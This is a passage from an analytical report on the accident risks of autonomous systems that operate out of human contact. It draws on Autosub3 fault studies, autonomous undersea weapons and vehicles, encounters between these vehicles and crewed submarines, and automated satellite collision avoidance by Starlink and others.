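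Temperature, salinity and pressure vary with depth, and sound bends as it passes through the layers, so a sonar that detects an object at one depth may miss it at another. Furgolle expects autonomous vehicles to need maps of currents and temperature profiles in advance, which many states treat as military secrets. A typical vehicle uses sound to measure its speed over the seabed, avoid obstacles and communicate. Poor sound conditions can degrade all three functions together, causing a common-mode failure.

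Autosub3's fault log includes examples of such interactions. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, record that engineers once removed an upward-looking sonar that measured currents, and as a side effect the vehicle headed off out of control. On another mission, a float meant to help with recovery came out early and its line jammed the propeller. This resembles the Fermi reactor accident, in which a part added for safety blocked the coolant.

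A third case is close to a small normal accident. A newly designed rudder motor overheated and seized, and Autosub3 spent most of the mission circling at depth. The team later found that someone had set the current limit to 3 amperes instead of 0.3, that cable ties held the wires tightly against the motor's case, that tape over them trapped the heat, and that the wires could not withstand high temperatures. Together, these faults still did not fully explain the high current.

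Autosub3 had a fault every 32 kilometres on average, or every 5.4 hours. At that rate, a vehicle with one contact a day would have four or five faults between contacts. This probably overstates the problem for a mature vehicle, because many of the missions were trials meant to expose weaknesses, and most of the faults were minor. Still, operators may see only the combined effect of several faults at the next contact, much as the operators at Three Mile Island saw the symptoms of several failures at once.

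When a vehicle disappears, investigators may have nothing to examine. Loh, Brito and colleagues, in *Human Error in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Deployment*, note that Autosub3's predecessor, Autosub2, vanished on an Antarctic mission in 2005 and that nobody knows exactly why. In another case, a research glider disappeared in the Weddell Sea because its operator had entered the wrong settings. Loh and colleagues argue that investigators who look for a single root cause in a chain of events can miss how technical, human and organisational causes interact, and they cite Three Mile Island as an accident with such deeper causes. That seems right, but these interactions are hard to investigate when the wreck is under an ice shelf.

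### How likely a fault is to sink the mission

The best evidence of how much these faults matter when nobody can intervene comes from the team that ran Autosub3. They wanted to send it under an Antarctic glacier and needed to know the odds of getting it back, but there were far too few comparable missions to estimate those odds from past losses. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) write in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* that assessing the risk of such complex systems relies on subjective judgement as much as on hard statistics.

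Brito and colleagues therefore gave the vehicle's history of 63 faults to ten specialists from outside the organisation that built it. The specialists estimated the probability that each fault would lead to the vehicle's loss in each of four environments: open water, coastal water, sea ice, and beneath an ice shelf. The main results use answers from the eight specialists who answered this question directly. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the team weighted the average by these ratings.

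| Environment | Chance of loss from the median fault | Level exceeded by the worst 5% of faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open water | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Coastal water | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| Sea ice | 8.8% | 36% |
| Ice shelf | 17% | 75% |

These are probabilities of loss once a fault has occurred, not for a whole mission. The faults and the vehicle are the same in every row, yet the median fault is more than nine times as likely to lead to loss under an ice shelf as in open water. A vehicle in trouble in open water can surface and transmit its position, but an ice shelf, typically 180 metres thick at its seaward edge, prevents it from surfacing.

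The exact values are less reliable than the pattern. For one fault, the experts' estimates for the ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%. The team also tried a different formula for combining answers, in which a single answer of zero overrides all the others. This lowered the median for the ice shelf from 17% to 2.3%. The team rejected the formula because it would have rated more than half of the faults in open water as harmless.

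In one fault, Autosub3 headed off after a sensor was removed. One expert put the chance of loss in open water at 80% and another at 0.5%, mostly because they made different assumptions about contact with the vehicle. The first assumed that nobody could still track it or order it to the surface, while the second assumed that those systems worked.

For the full set of missions under the glacier, with no sea ice in front of it, the more optimistic experts put the risk of losing the vehicle at 53%, and the others put it at 86%. The owner would accept 20%. To reduce the risk to that level, the team redesigned a faulty part and planned to watch the vehicle for its first 43 kilometres in water where a ship could recover it, because much of the estimated risk came early in a mission. The reduced estimate relied only on the optimistic experts' judgments.

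In early 2009, Autosub3 covered 510 kilometres beneath the Pine Island Glacier and came back. On one mission it struck the ice 55 kilometres in, damaged its nose, and made its own way out to the meeting point. According to Brito and Griffiths, the team's experts thought such an incident had a 58% chance of ending in loss. They then put the risk of two further missions at 9%, the owner agreed, and both succeeded. This outcome is weak evidence for or against the estimates, because a vehicle would usually survive a 20% risk of loss and would survive a 53% risk nearly half the time.

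These findings should be applied to military craft with care. Autosub3 had no enemy, carried no weapon, and had engineers nearby for much of its life. The study also counted only the loss of the vehicle, whereas the greater worry with an armed vehicle is harm to other people. But the comparison between environments probably still applies, because the need for secrecy can prevent a vehicle from surfacing, as ice does. A vehicle near a hostile coast could surface when something breaks, but it might then reveal its mission or be captured. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American undersea vehicle within sight of the ship operating it. If a navy rules out surfacing, the vehicle loses its best safe stop, and open water becomes more like the environment in the last row of the table.

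### Weapons that already acted alone

Navies have used weapons they cannot communicate with for more than a century. A contact mine explodes when a vessel touches it, and whoever laid it cannot control which vessel or when. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines dealt with this by limiting how long such weapons could stay dangerous. It permits unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.

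Like permission that expires, all three rules work without any message. But they are strictest about weapons that move. An anchored mine that stays in place has no fixed time limit, and crews are still clearing the Baltic of mines from both world wars.

The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American weapon from the Cold War, was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. Its sensors compared passing sounds with stored signatures of enemy submarines, and a match released the torpedo with no human decision at that moment. The navy could not update the signatures after laying the weapon. UNIDIR notes that CAPTOR raised little concern about human control and asks whether this was because it could hardly move. If so, large undersea vehicles deserve more concern, since they could lie in wait like a moored mine and also travel long distances like a ship.

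Torpedoes do move, and they can hit the submarine that fired them. In October 1944, the last torpedo fired by the American submarine *Tang* curved left and came round in a circle. The captain saw it and called for emergency speed, but it hit the submarine about 20 seconds after launch. Of the 87 men on board, 78 died. The submarine *Tullibee* had probably sunk in the same way seven months earlier, leaving one survivor.

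These accidents were tightly coupled but not complex. Everyone on *Tang*'s bridge understood what was happening, and with only 20 seconds to act, a radio link to the torpedo would hardly have helped. The remedy was a mechanism that shuts a torpedo down if it turns back too far. It works because the error is simple and the torpedo can detect it by itself. A vehicle that has mistaken a neutral submarine for an enemy has no similarly simple way to detect its error.

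### What large vehicles can do

The newest craft are much bigger than Autosub3, and navies want them to travel far and carry weapons. Furgolle gives the following picture as of January 2026:

| Vehicle | Country | Size and status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orca | United States | 10 tons or more, launched from a pier or a specialised ship |
| Ghost Shark | Australia | first vehicle delivered by November 2025, more on order |
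| AJX-002 | China | about 20 metres long, shown at a parade in September 2025 |
| Excalibur | United Kingdom | 19 tons, in trials with an experimental squadron |
| Sarma | Russia | designed for long missions under the ice cap |
| Poseidon | Russia | 22 metres, nuclear-armed and reportedly nuclear-powered; declared operational, but its effectiveness is unproven |

China has also built craft more than 40 metres long, and one it revealed in 2023 has torpedo tubes. But many of the large vehicles navies have unveiled are still demonstrators or in early tests, and their real abilities are unknown. Militaries still use undersea vehicles of all sizes mainly for surveillance and dealing with mines.

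Furgolle calls full autonomy for military operations "embryonic". Today's vehicles can plan a route, avoid obstacles and adjust to what their sensors detect, but only within limits that people programmed beforehand. Progress beyond this depends largely on whether AI can combine uncertain information and make decisions in such an opaque environment. Furgolle's judgement of autonomy could therefore become outdated quickly. The judgement of communications will last longer, because better onboard software does not change how poorly radio travels through seawater.

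A weapon does not need full autonomy to be effective. In December 2025, Ukraine struck a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, probably with a submerged attack drone. A submarine at its berth is about the easiest target for an undersea vehicle because its position is known in advance. Limited autonomy can both lower and raise the risk of accidents. A vehicle that follows a fixed plan is easier to predict than one that makes its own. But it has fewer ways to respond when the plan no longer fits, and people cannot help if they are out of contact with it.

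### Is the ocean empty enough?

One argument for accepting these weapons is that the sea is "uncluttered". There are few civilians under water and not many on the surface, so a mistake there would be less likely to kill bystanders than one in a city. UNIDIR reports that some experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear at sea first, and that some people saw it as a fairly uncontroversial place to try them.

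UNIDIR argues that the parts of the ocean navies fight over are busy, even though most of the ocean is empty. It compares the sea with outer space, which is also vast but has a few very crowded orbits. The busy areas include the Red Sea and the waters around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas, and melting ice is opening up the Arctic. Cheap vehicles will add to the traffic. Different legal rules also apply on the high seas, in coastal waters and in the economic zones between them, so instructions that are lawful for a vehicle in one area may not be lawful in another.

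The reply is convincing for armed vehicles, since a weapon is of little use where there is nothing to attack. The argument from emptiness is stronger for survey craft, which often work in remote waters. The Autosub3 study also offers it some support. Coastal water has ships, divers, fishing gear and strong tides, yet the experts thought the median fault was only slightly more dangerous to the vehicle there than in the open sea. Whether the vehicle could reach the surface mattered far more. However, that result does not cover danger to the divers.

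A lost or mistaken vehicle can hit fewer people and objects in empty water, but the emptiness does not help operators recall it faster or detect that its position is drifting. Operators can also rely on that emptiness least in the straits and harbour approaches where a navy is most likely to send armed vehicles and where its own crewed submarines have to pass.

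## Autonomous vehicles meeting crewed submarines

A submerged submarine usually detects other submarines by listening, and it relies on its headquarters to keep friendly ones out of its way. If an unannounced autonomous vehicle enters the same water, the two may not detect each other, and only the submarine has people on board who can react. Each may move slowly and tolerate some error on its own, but once they are close together, they can collide in less than five minutes.

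### How allies keep submarines apart

Allied navies try to keep submarines and undersea vehicles from meeting through waterspace management, which assigns them separate areas and depths. In November 2009, Vice-Admiral Bruce Donaldson told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence that each NATO country has an operating authority that directs its submarines and regularly contacts its allies' authorities, while a NATO body keeps a central record of submarine movements in each area. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a Canadian officer compared the operating authorities to a referee and said the system had worked very well for at least three or four decades.

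According to Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral*, whoever plans a naval activity notifies the responsible authority beforehand to avoid interference with submarines, and the authority reroutes its submarines or asks the planner to reconsider. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, watch aircraft and redirect them as they fly. Prior notice suits vessels that are out of contact because they can stay separated without further messages.

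However, it holds only while each vessel's position estimate is accurate. A vehicle whose estimate drifts by just over a kilometre a day would be about 11 kilometres off after ten days without a fix. Planners would need a margin that wide on both sides of its track, so two such vehicles would not fit side by side in a strait 40 kilometres across. Planners could separate them by depth instead, since a pressure gauge does not drift this way, but shallow water has room for few layers.

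Rivals have no such arrangement. Donaldson told the committee that the NATO process covers only allied submarines, and that Canada and the United States track the others by surveillance. A navy that joined a rival's scheme would have to disclose where its submarines were going, which would remove most of the reason for having them. Rear Admiral William Merz, who then oversaw American submarine operations from the mid-Pacific to Suez, called the situation "air traffic control without any control". Reynolds reports in *U.S. Rear Admiral Says Global Underwater Traffic Control Needed* that Merz wanted a technological solution but warned that global management could defeat the purpose of a stealthy submarine. Merz expected uncrewed vehicles to complicate matters further.

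Rivals have sometimes sent letters after an encounter instead of giving notice beforehand. When the Russian navy detected a foreign submarine near Murmansk in March 1992, the general staff wrote to every country with nuclear submarines to ask whose it was. The Pentagon had not replied when a Russian admiral spoke to The Christian Science Monitor for *Cold War Lingers In Underwater Cat-and-Mouse Game*.

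The system doesn't cover civilian vehicles either. Hydro International found no national or international body that oversees their underwater movements, only informal agreements and occasional requests for information. It describes universities that unknowingly put listening buoys in areas submarines were known to use.

### How an encounter could unfold

Suppose a country sends a survey vehicle along a fixed route at 5 knots and tells nobody outside its own navy. A rival's submarine approaches from the other direction at 10 knots. Its sonar operator picks up a faint sound two kilometres ahead.

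Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. To estimate range and course, the crew compares bearings over several minutes, usually after turning its own boat, and assumes the other vessel is keeping a steady course and speed. Trained crews make mistakes in these estimates even with large, noisy ships. In 2018 a British submarine came within 50 to 100 metres of a ferry because the submarine's crew had misjudged the ferry's range and speed, according to Forces News' *Incidents Between Submarines And Civilian Vessels*.

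The vehicle now reaches a waypoint in its plan and turns. The turn spoils the crew's estimate, and if it happens to point the vehicle at the submarine, it looks like pursuit. Many undersea vehicles are torpedo-shaped and have electric motors, and some send out sonar pulses to avoid obstacles, as a homing torpedo does to find its target. A good operator has one strong reason to doubt that this is a torpedo, because it is far too slow, but speed is hard to judge from a few bearings on a faint sound.

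The crew can dismiss the sound, turn away, slow down or switch on active sonar, which sends out pulses and measures the echoes. If they believe it is a torpedo, they may release decoys, accelerate, and fire back along the bearing it came from. The time they have to respond depends on when they first hear the sound and how fast the distance to its source is shrinking.

| Distance at detection | 5 knots | 15 knots | 24 knots | 50 knots |
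| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6 km | 30 min | 9 min 50 s | 6 min 10 s | 3 min |
| 2 km | 13 min | 4 min 20 s | 2 min 40 s | 1 min 20 s |
| 200 m | 1 min 20 s | 26 s | 16 s | 8 s |

A vehicle closing at 15 knots from two kilometres away will reach a submarine in about 4 minutes 20 seconds. If the crew needs a minute to recognise the danger and the submarine needs another minute to move clear, the intervention window is about 2 minutes 20 seconds, which is enough for a decision but not for a long discussion. A crew that mistakes the vehicle for a 50-knot torpedo, however, will think it has only 1 minute 20 seconds before impact, which leaves it much less time to discover the mistake.

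The first row is roughly the range of a high-resolution active sonar. In The War Zone's *Why Multi-Billion Dollar Nuclear Submarines Still Run Into Things Underwater*, a former American sonar operator puts that range at about 5,000 yards. The operator says submarines rarely use this sonar because others can hear its pulses from at least twice as far away.

Nobody ashore can help in time when an autonomous vehicle meets a crewed submarine. When the American submarine *Connecticut* hit an underwater mountain in 2021, it sent its first report 22 minutes later, after it had surfaced. With a similar delay, a controller who decided instantly and could reach the vehicle would still be about 18 minutes too late. The vehicle's owners would probably learn that something was wrong only when it missed its next contact, perhaps half a day later, and would not know whether it had met a submarine or sprung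 a leak.

### What past collisions can show

On the night of 3 February 2009, the British submarine *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic. Each was built to carry 16 nuclear missiles. Milmo (2009) reports in *So, Admiral, what have you got to say about the nuclear submarine crash?* that the impact destroyed the French boat's sonar dome, which was meant to detect other submarines. Both navies said that nobody was hurt and that the weapons and reactors were safe. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nuclear subs collided in Atlantic this month* (2009), France at first announced that its submarine had hit a submerged object, perhaps a shipping container, and the public learned of the collision only ten days later, after British media reported it.

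The case is good evidence that two very capable submarines can meet without either crew knowing in time. Milmo notes that missile submarines tend to operate in the same deep, quiet parts of the ocean, so their positions are not random, although defence sources called the coincidence "infinitesimal". It is less clear whether prior notice could have prevented the accident. Hydro International partly blames France's absence from NATO's waterspace management scheme, since France had left the alliance's military command in 1966. Milmo understood that France did share locations, which would mean that prior notice was given and did not prevent the accident.

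Collisions between rival submarines more closely resemble an encounter between an autonomous vehicle and a crewed submarine. On 11 February 1992, a Russian Sierra-class submarine was surfacing near Murmansk when it struck the American *Baton Rouge* from below. In *Submarine Collision off Murmansk*, Miasnikov (1993) estimated how far away each crew could have heard the other. Breaking waves make shallow water noisy, and echoes from the surface and the seabed scatter a submarine's sound. He estimated that *Baton Rouge* could have heard a quiet Sierra at only a couple of hundred metres in nearly ideal conditions, and not at all if the Sierra was directly behind. He concluded that probably neither crew heard the other, although some press accounts described a chase. His figures are based on open sources, not on either boat's recordings, but they explain the collision better than a chase does.

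An undersea vehicle might be harder to hear than a Sierra, because it is small and has no reactor pumps. In such water, the bottom row of the table is then the realistic one, and at 15 knots the crew has 26 seconds, too little time to complete an evasive turn. They would also have no time to interpret the sound, so they could hardly mistake the vehicle for a torpedo.

In March 1993 the American submarine *Grayling* struck a Russian missile submarine in the Barents Sea. President Clinton promised a review, but the patrols continued at a reduced pace, according to *Submarine incident off Kola Peninsula*. In 1970 the American *Tautog* had hit a Soviet submarine in the Pacific. The Soviet boat made its way home, but for about two decades Americans who knew of the collision believed it had sunk with its crew.

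The *Connecticut* case provides an unusually full record of how a crew handled doubtful signals, though it has no bearing on how rivals treat each other because the submarine hit terrain, not another vessel. Cavanaugh (2021), in *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object*, found that the submarine was moving at about 24 knots through a poorly surveyed area when its soundings showed shallower water than the chart did. Two minutes before the impact, the watch discussed switching the depth sounder to a mode that others could hear more easily. The officer in charge meant to ask the captain's permission, although the captain's standing orders did not require it. He did not consider slowing down. At about the time of the impact, the sonar supervisor noticed a trace near the bow, and the crew classified it as marine life.

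Cavanaugh called the grounding preventable and blamed accumulated errors in planning, watchkeeping and risk management. By Perrow's later standard, it was closer to neglect than to a normal accident. The finding that this crew explained away ambiguous signs is more useful for understanding encounters with vehicles. People usually worry about the opposite danger, that a crew will see a threat in a harmless sound. *Connecticut*'s first satellite fix on the surface also showed that it was 1,200 yards from its plotted position, so an expensive crewed submarine can drift out of its assigned water too.

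China's seizure of an American undersea glider in December 2016 is the best-known incident between rivals involving an uncrewed craft. The glider had been following a programmed survey route in the South China Sea, and the survey ship *Bowditch* was about to recover it. A Chinese submarine rescue ship sent out a small boat and took the glider, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. SHINE's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* reports that China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an "unidentified device" and examined it to protect passing ships. In Reuters' *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016), an American official called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that no other state may board or seize it. China returned the glider after four days.

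This was a deliberate act at the surface, in front of witnesses from both countries, so it is weak evidence about encounters in which neither side knows the other is there. It does suggest that a navy will do things to an uncrewed craft that it would be unlikely to try with a crewed one. The two governments also had time to negotiate because nobody was hurt and both knew what had happened, and neither condition is certain under water.

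### Could such an encounter start a war?

A chance meeting could lead to war only if a submarine crew misread a rival's vehicle and serious harm resulted. A government would then have to take that harm for an attack and retaliate before it learned the facts.

The claim that autonomous vehicles and crewed submarines would meet is probably the easiest to accept. Suppose one submarine and one vehicle move at random in a square of sea 100 kilometres on a side, with a relative speed of 20 kilometres an hour. They would pass within 200 metres of each other horizontally about once every 52 days. In water 200 metres deep, they would collide about once every 14 years. With ten vehicles, the submarine would have a close pass every five days and a collision roughly every 16 months. Real submarines and vehicles do not move at random, and they would meet more often in a strait and less often if they patrolled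 different depths.

Undersea vehicles are light, and the calculation suggests they are still too few to cause many close passes or collisions. But both increase in direct proportion to the number of vehicles, and navies are buying more. Merz said that a growing number of countries saw them as much more affordable than crewed submarines. Close passes are also nearly a hundred times as common as collisions in this example, so what crews do when they hear something nearby matters more than how often they hit it.

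An autonomous vehicle without explosives is very unlikely to sink a submarine by colliding with it, because such vehicles are relatively light. A 19-ton vehicle like Britain's Excalibur that met a submarine at a closing speed of 15 knots would deliver about as much energy as a family car at 100 kilometres an hour. *Connecticut* hit the seamount with more than a thousand times as much energy, and the collision injured 11 people but did not sink the submarine. A vehicle could still damage a propeller or a sonar, and one that carried explosives could do far more harm.

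Serious harm would more likely come from a weapon fired by mistake. A submarine crew that believes a torpedo is coming has good reason to act quickly, because waiting for certainty could kill everyone on board. If the crew mistook an autonomous vehicle for a torpedo and shot only at the vehicle, its owner would lose a machine. But a crew that hears a torpedo assumes that someone launched it, and a shot back along the bearing could hit another submarine, especially if the vehicle's parent boat is nearby. None of the collisions described above involved such a shot, so this part of the argument rests on crews' incentives, not precedent.

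Governments would then have to interpret fragments of evidence. Secrecy and the possibility of denial make this harder, and RMIT University's *Australia's Trade and the Threat of Autonomous Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles* lists deniability among the attractions of these craft. A country that says its vehicle was only surveying cannot easily prove it without handing over the vehicle's software and route. But people who don't know what happened do not always suspect an attack. France suspected a container before it suspected a submarine, and the owners of a missing vehicle can suspect many ordinary faults first.

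Past collisions between submarines did not start wars. This is evidence against the last steps of the argument, but it is weaker than it seems because there have been few collisions. Even 20 collisions without a war would be statistically compatible with a risk of war of up to about 14% per collision. People believe the risk was lower because of what they know about governments, not because of the count. The known collisions also happened in peacetime, and both governments usually had a surviving crew who could tell them what had happened. If a submarine disappeared during a crisis, with a rival's vehicles known to be in the area, its government would have worse information and less patience.

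A chance encounter in peacetime therefore looks unlikely to start a war. The least likely step is a government's decision to retaliate over a collision it cannot explain. A mistaken shot is more plausible, and no government would have to decide on it. In Perrow's terms, the coupling is very tight for the few minutes a vehicle and a submarine are close. It loosens once the matter reaches people ashore, who can choose to wait and ask questions.

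### Rules for encounters

The international collision regulations of 1972 set rules for which surface vessels must give way and which lights they must show. They define a vessel as a craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water", so it is debatable whether an uncrewed craft that travels underwater qualifies. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that "vessel" and "ship" have no single meaning in law. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not define "ship", while the convention on pollution from ships covers vessels of any type operating in the marine environment.

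A broader definition would not help much, because the duties assume a surface vessel. A submerged craft cannot keep a lookout by sight or display lights. The law of the sea does require submarines and other underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag when exercising the right of innocent passage in another country's territorial waters. Outside those waters they may stay submerged.

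The United States and the Soviet Union made their own agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* traces it to a 1968 American proposal for talks, which followed several collisions and unsafe flights past ships. The agreement governs how warships and aircraft manoeuvre near each other and which signals they use. Its main provision for submerged submarines requires ships exercising with them to display a warning signal, and it has no procedure for two submerged craft that meet by accident. The collisions near Murmansk happened while the agreement was in force.

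In 2014 navies around the western Pacific, including those of China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The voluntary code relies on safe distances, radio calls and standard signals between ships and aircraft. An autonomous vehicle at depth would not receive a radio call and would have nobody on board to answer one.

RMIT University recommends protocols for encounters between undersea vehicles and commercial ships. A protocol for submarines would have to work without the vessels exchanging messages, like the old rule that a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. Countries could agree, for example, that an unarmed vehicle that detects a large vessel nearby will hold its course and depth, not turn towards the vessel, and emit a sonar pulse that no torpedo uses. This would help a crew tell a survey craft from a weapon, but only if the crew trusted its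 rival not to program a torpedo to behave the same way. The vehicle would also have to make a sound that anyone could recognise, and many navies buy these craft because they are hard to find.

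## Satellites that avoid collisions automatically

Radars and telescopes can track satellites far more easily than sonar can track submarines, and gravity makes most of a satellite's path predictable. Operators can often predict a possible collision days ahead and move the satellite. But every avoidance manoeuvre makes earlier forecasts of that satellite's path wrong. When thousands of satellites move automatically, manoeuvres meant to prevent collisions can cause the unforeseen interactions that Perrow called complexity.

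### From tracking to manoeuvre

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Finding one requires forecasting both paths. The US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron tracks and catalogues objects in orbit. Operators can add to the catalogue by uploading an ephemeris, a file of a satellite's predicted positions and planned manoeuvres, to Space-Track.org.

Hejduk, Miller and colleagues write in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that the squadron's computers then move an imaginary box along each satellite's predicted path every eight hours and look for other objects that enter it. For each one, the operator receives a message giving the predicted positions of that object and the satellite at closest approach, and how uncertain those positions are.

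The operator then works out a probability of collision. If the two objects pass each other quickly and the uncertainty is the same in every direction, a good approximation is:

> probability ≈ (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the combined uncertainty in their positions. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical pair with R = 10 metres and d = 500 metres. The last two columns show whether the satellite would move under a common industry threshold and under SpaceX's.

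| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Threshold 1 in 10,000 | Threshold 3 in 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 2 in 100 million | stay | stay |
| 350 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | move | move |
| 5 km | 2 in a million | stay | move |
| 15 km | 2 in 10 million | stay | stay |

The calculated probability of a collision can be low because good data make the operator confident of a miss, or because the data are so poor that the other object could be almost anywhere. A program that uses only the probability cannot distinguish these cases. A very low threshold helps, but in the last row the satellite would not maneuver even with SpaceX's threshold.

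If the probability is too high, the operator plans a small thruster burn, checks that the new path creates no new conjunction, and publishes a new ephemeris.

### What Starlink does without a person

SpaceX's Starlink fleet, which provides internet access, has more than 11,000 satellites and has automated most of this process.

| Step | Who or what does it |
| --- | --- |
| Tracking other objects | military sensors and, more recently, star-tracking cameras on Starlink satellites |
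| Screening for conjunctions | the squadron's computers and SpaceX's own screening platform |
| Calculating the risk and choosing a manoeuvre | software on the satellite |
| Firing the thrusters | the satellite |
| Publishing the new path | SpaceX's ground system |
| Setting the threshold and negotiating with other operators | people |

In the system Hejduk and colleagues described in 2023, each satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours about every ten minutes. Routine plans become fixed 12 hours before they take effect, and after that only the collision-avoidance software may change them. SpaceX asks the squadron to use a large screening box, so each satellite also receives data on objects it might meet if it moved. The software can then test a manoeuvre on board without waiting for another screening.

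SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that its satellites plan avoidance "without human input", with people in an oversight role, according to Tesmanian's *Starlink orbital safety*. The satellites therefore do not wait for a person, but staff can intervene. SpaceX's *Satellite Operators* says staff are available to other operators around the clock. Staff can also order a satellite not to manoeuvre if the other operator prefers to move, as Wccftech's *Starlink Responds To NASA Concerns* reports.

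Hejduk and colleagues think "autonomous" is a slightly misleading word for automatic collision avoidance. If a satellite is in constant contact with the ground, it hardly matters whether the computer that plans the manoeuvre is in orbit or in an office, as long as other operators learn of the plan in time.

In its July report to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) says its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total of 207,152 averages one every 76 seconds. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) gives 148,696 for the previous six months, so the total rose by 39%.

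SpaceX's satellites move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the common threshold is 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance. SpaceX's threshold used to be higher. Space Explored's *SpaceX reaffirms importance of space sustainability for Starlink and other satellites* (2022) put it at 1 in 100,000.

Most of these manoeuvres did not prevent a collision. If each had responded to a risk of 3 in 10 million, never manoeuvring would have led to about one collision in eight years. The actual rate would be higher, since some of the risks were well above the threshold. A large fleet still has good reason to be cautious, because small risks add up. If it ignored 200,000 encounters with an average risk of 1 in 100,000, it should expect two collisions.

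SpaceX also lists 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres:

| Cause | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched objects that nobody had screened properly | 5 |
| Space-Track.org outage | 3 |
| Manoeuvring satellite with a poor ephemeris or none | 2 |

This is SpaceX's own account, and few other operators have to publish anything comparable. If the account is right, the weak point was information from outside the fleet. The three cases caused by an outage are a small example of common-mode failure, because many operators rely on the same website for warnings.

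### When two fleets both move

Suppose satellite B is due to pass 100 metres above satellite A. A's software commands a climb of 300 metres, which would put A 200 metres above B. B's software commands a climb of 200 metres, which would put B 300 metres above A. Each manoeuvre is safe if the other satellite stays on its published path, but together they put both satellites at the same height.

SpaceX and NASA avoid this by agreement. SpaceX moves its satellites, while NASA announces its manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. When other operators' satellites pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees that the other operator will act early and Starlink will act late if the risk remains. In Perrow's terms, this adds slack, because there is still time for a second attempt if the first fails.

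Outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months. Having one company do nearly all the moving is wasteful, but it simplifies the system because most of the objects Starlink avoids stay on course. Starlink's good record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if two large automated fleets shared an altitude. Hejduk and colleagues call that situation "simply not resolvable" under the old arrangements, because each fleet finalises its plans too late for the other to learn of them.

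They also suggest that a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between an Iridium satellite and a Russian one. The comparison is weak, because the Russian satellite had long been defunct and could not have changed course.

NASA and SpaceX tested a remedy with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites. The designers first considered a database that would accept a new flight path only if it conflicted with no existing one. They dropped the idea because it penalised operators who updated their forecasts often. A routine correction could fail the check and oblige the operator to move its satellite, even though it had planned no manoeuvre. Operators could avoid this by reporting less often, but safety requires frequent updates.

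The version they chose screens new paths in under a minute and lets each operator claim or refuse responsibility for a close approach. NASA reported in March 2025 that a Starling satellite had accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre itself. The test shows that two automated systems can divide the work when their owners cooperate. But one side had only four satellites, and the experimenters planned to have people watching with a switch to stop the test.

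### Aeolus and the missed messages

In an earlier encounter, people coordinated by email. In late August 2019, US tracking data suggested that a Starlink satellite might hit Aeolus, the European Space Agency's (ESA) wind-measuring satellite, on Monday 2 September. ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and within a day SpaceX replied that it had no plan to move its satellite (ESA, 2019). According to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*, SpaceX put the risk at 1 in 50,000 at the time.

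The collision risk passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening and reached about 1 in 1,000 by Sunday. During a US holiday weekend, a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept its operator from seeing the messages about the increase. ESA decided to act alone. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, starting 48 minutes before the predicted encounter, to pass safely above the other satellite.

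The episode had several small failures but no accident, mainly because there was plenty of time. SpaceX had also said its satellite would not manoeuvre, which let ESA plan around a fixed path. SpaceX had switched off automatic avoidance on that satellite because it was testing the satellite in an unusually low orbit. With the software running, the Starlink satellite might have moved too, which could have made Aeolus's manoeuvre unnecessary or, without a shared plan, unsafe.

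### The storm of May 2024

In May 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in about two decades heated the upper atmosphere and made it expand, which increased the drag on satellites in low orbit. Satellites began to sink, and their software raised them again. Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, found that nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit, most of them Starlink satellites, manoeuvred at once.

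Position forecasts failed because the storm changed the paths of objects that could not manoeuvre and also led thousands of others to move. Parker and Linares concluded that identifying possible collisions was very difficult or impossible during the storm and for days afterwards. Forecasters had also predicted the storm's strength and duration poorly, even a day ahead. If extra drag is steady, the position error it causes grows roughly with the square of time, so doubling a forecast's age roughly quadruples that error.

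This is the clearest case in orbit of automatic actions interacting on a large scale. Each satellite sensibly held its altitude, but the combined effect left operators with much less accurate information about the traffic. No collision followed, but that is only weak evidence that the next storm will be harmless, because even a much higher risk than usual would probably not cause a collision within a few days.

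### Manoeuvres without warning

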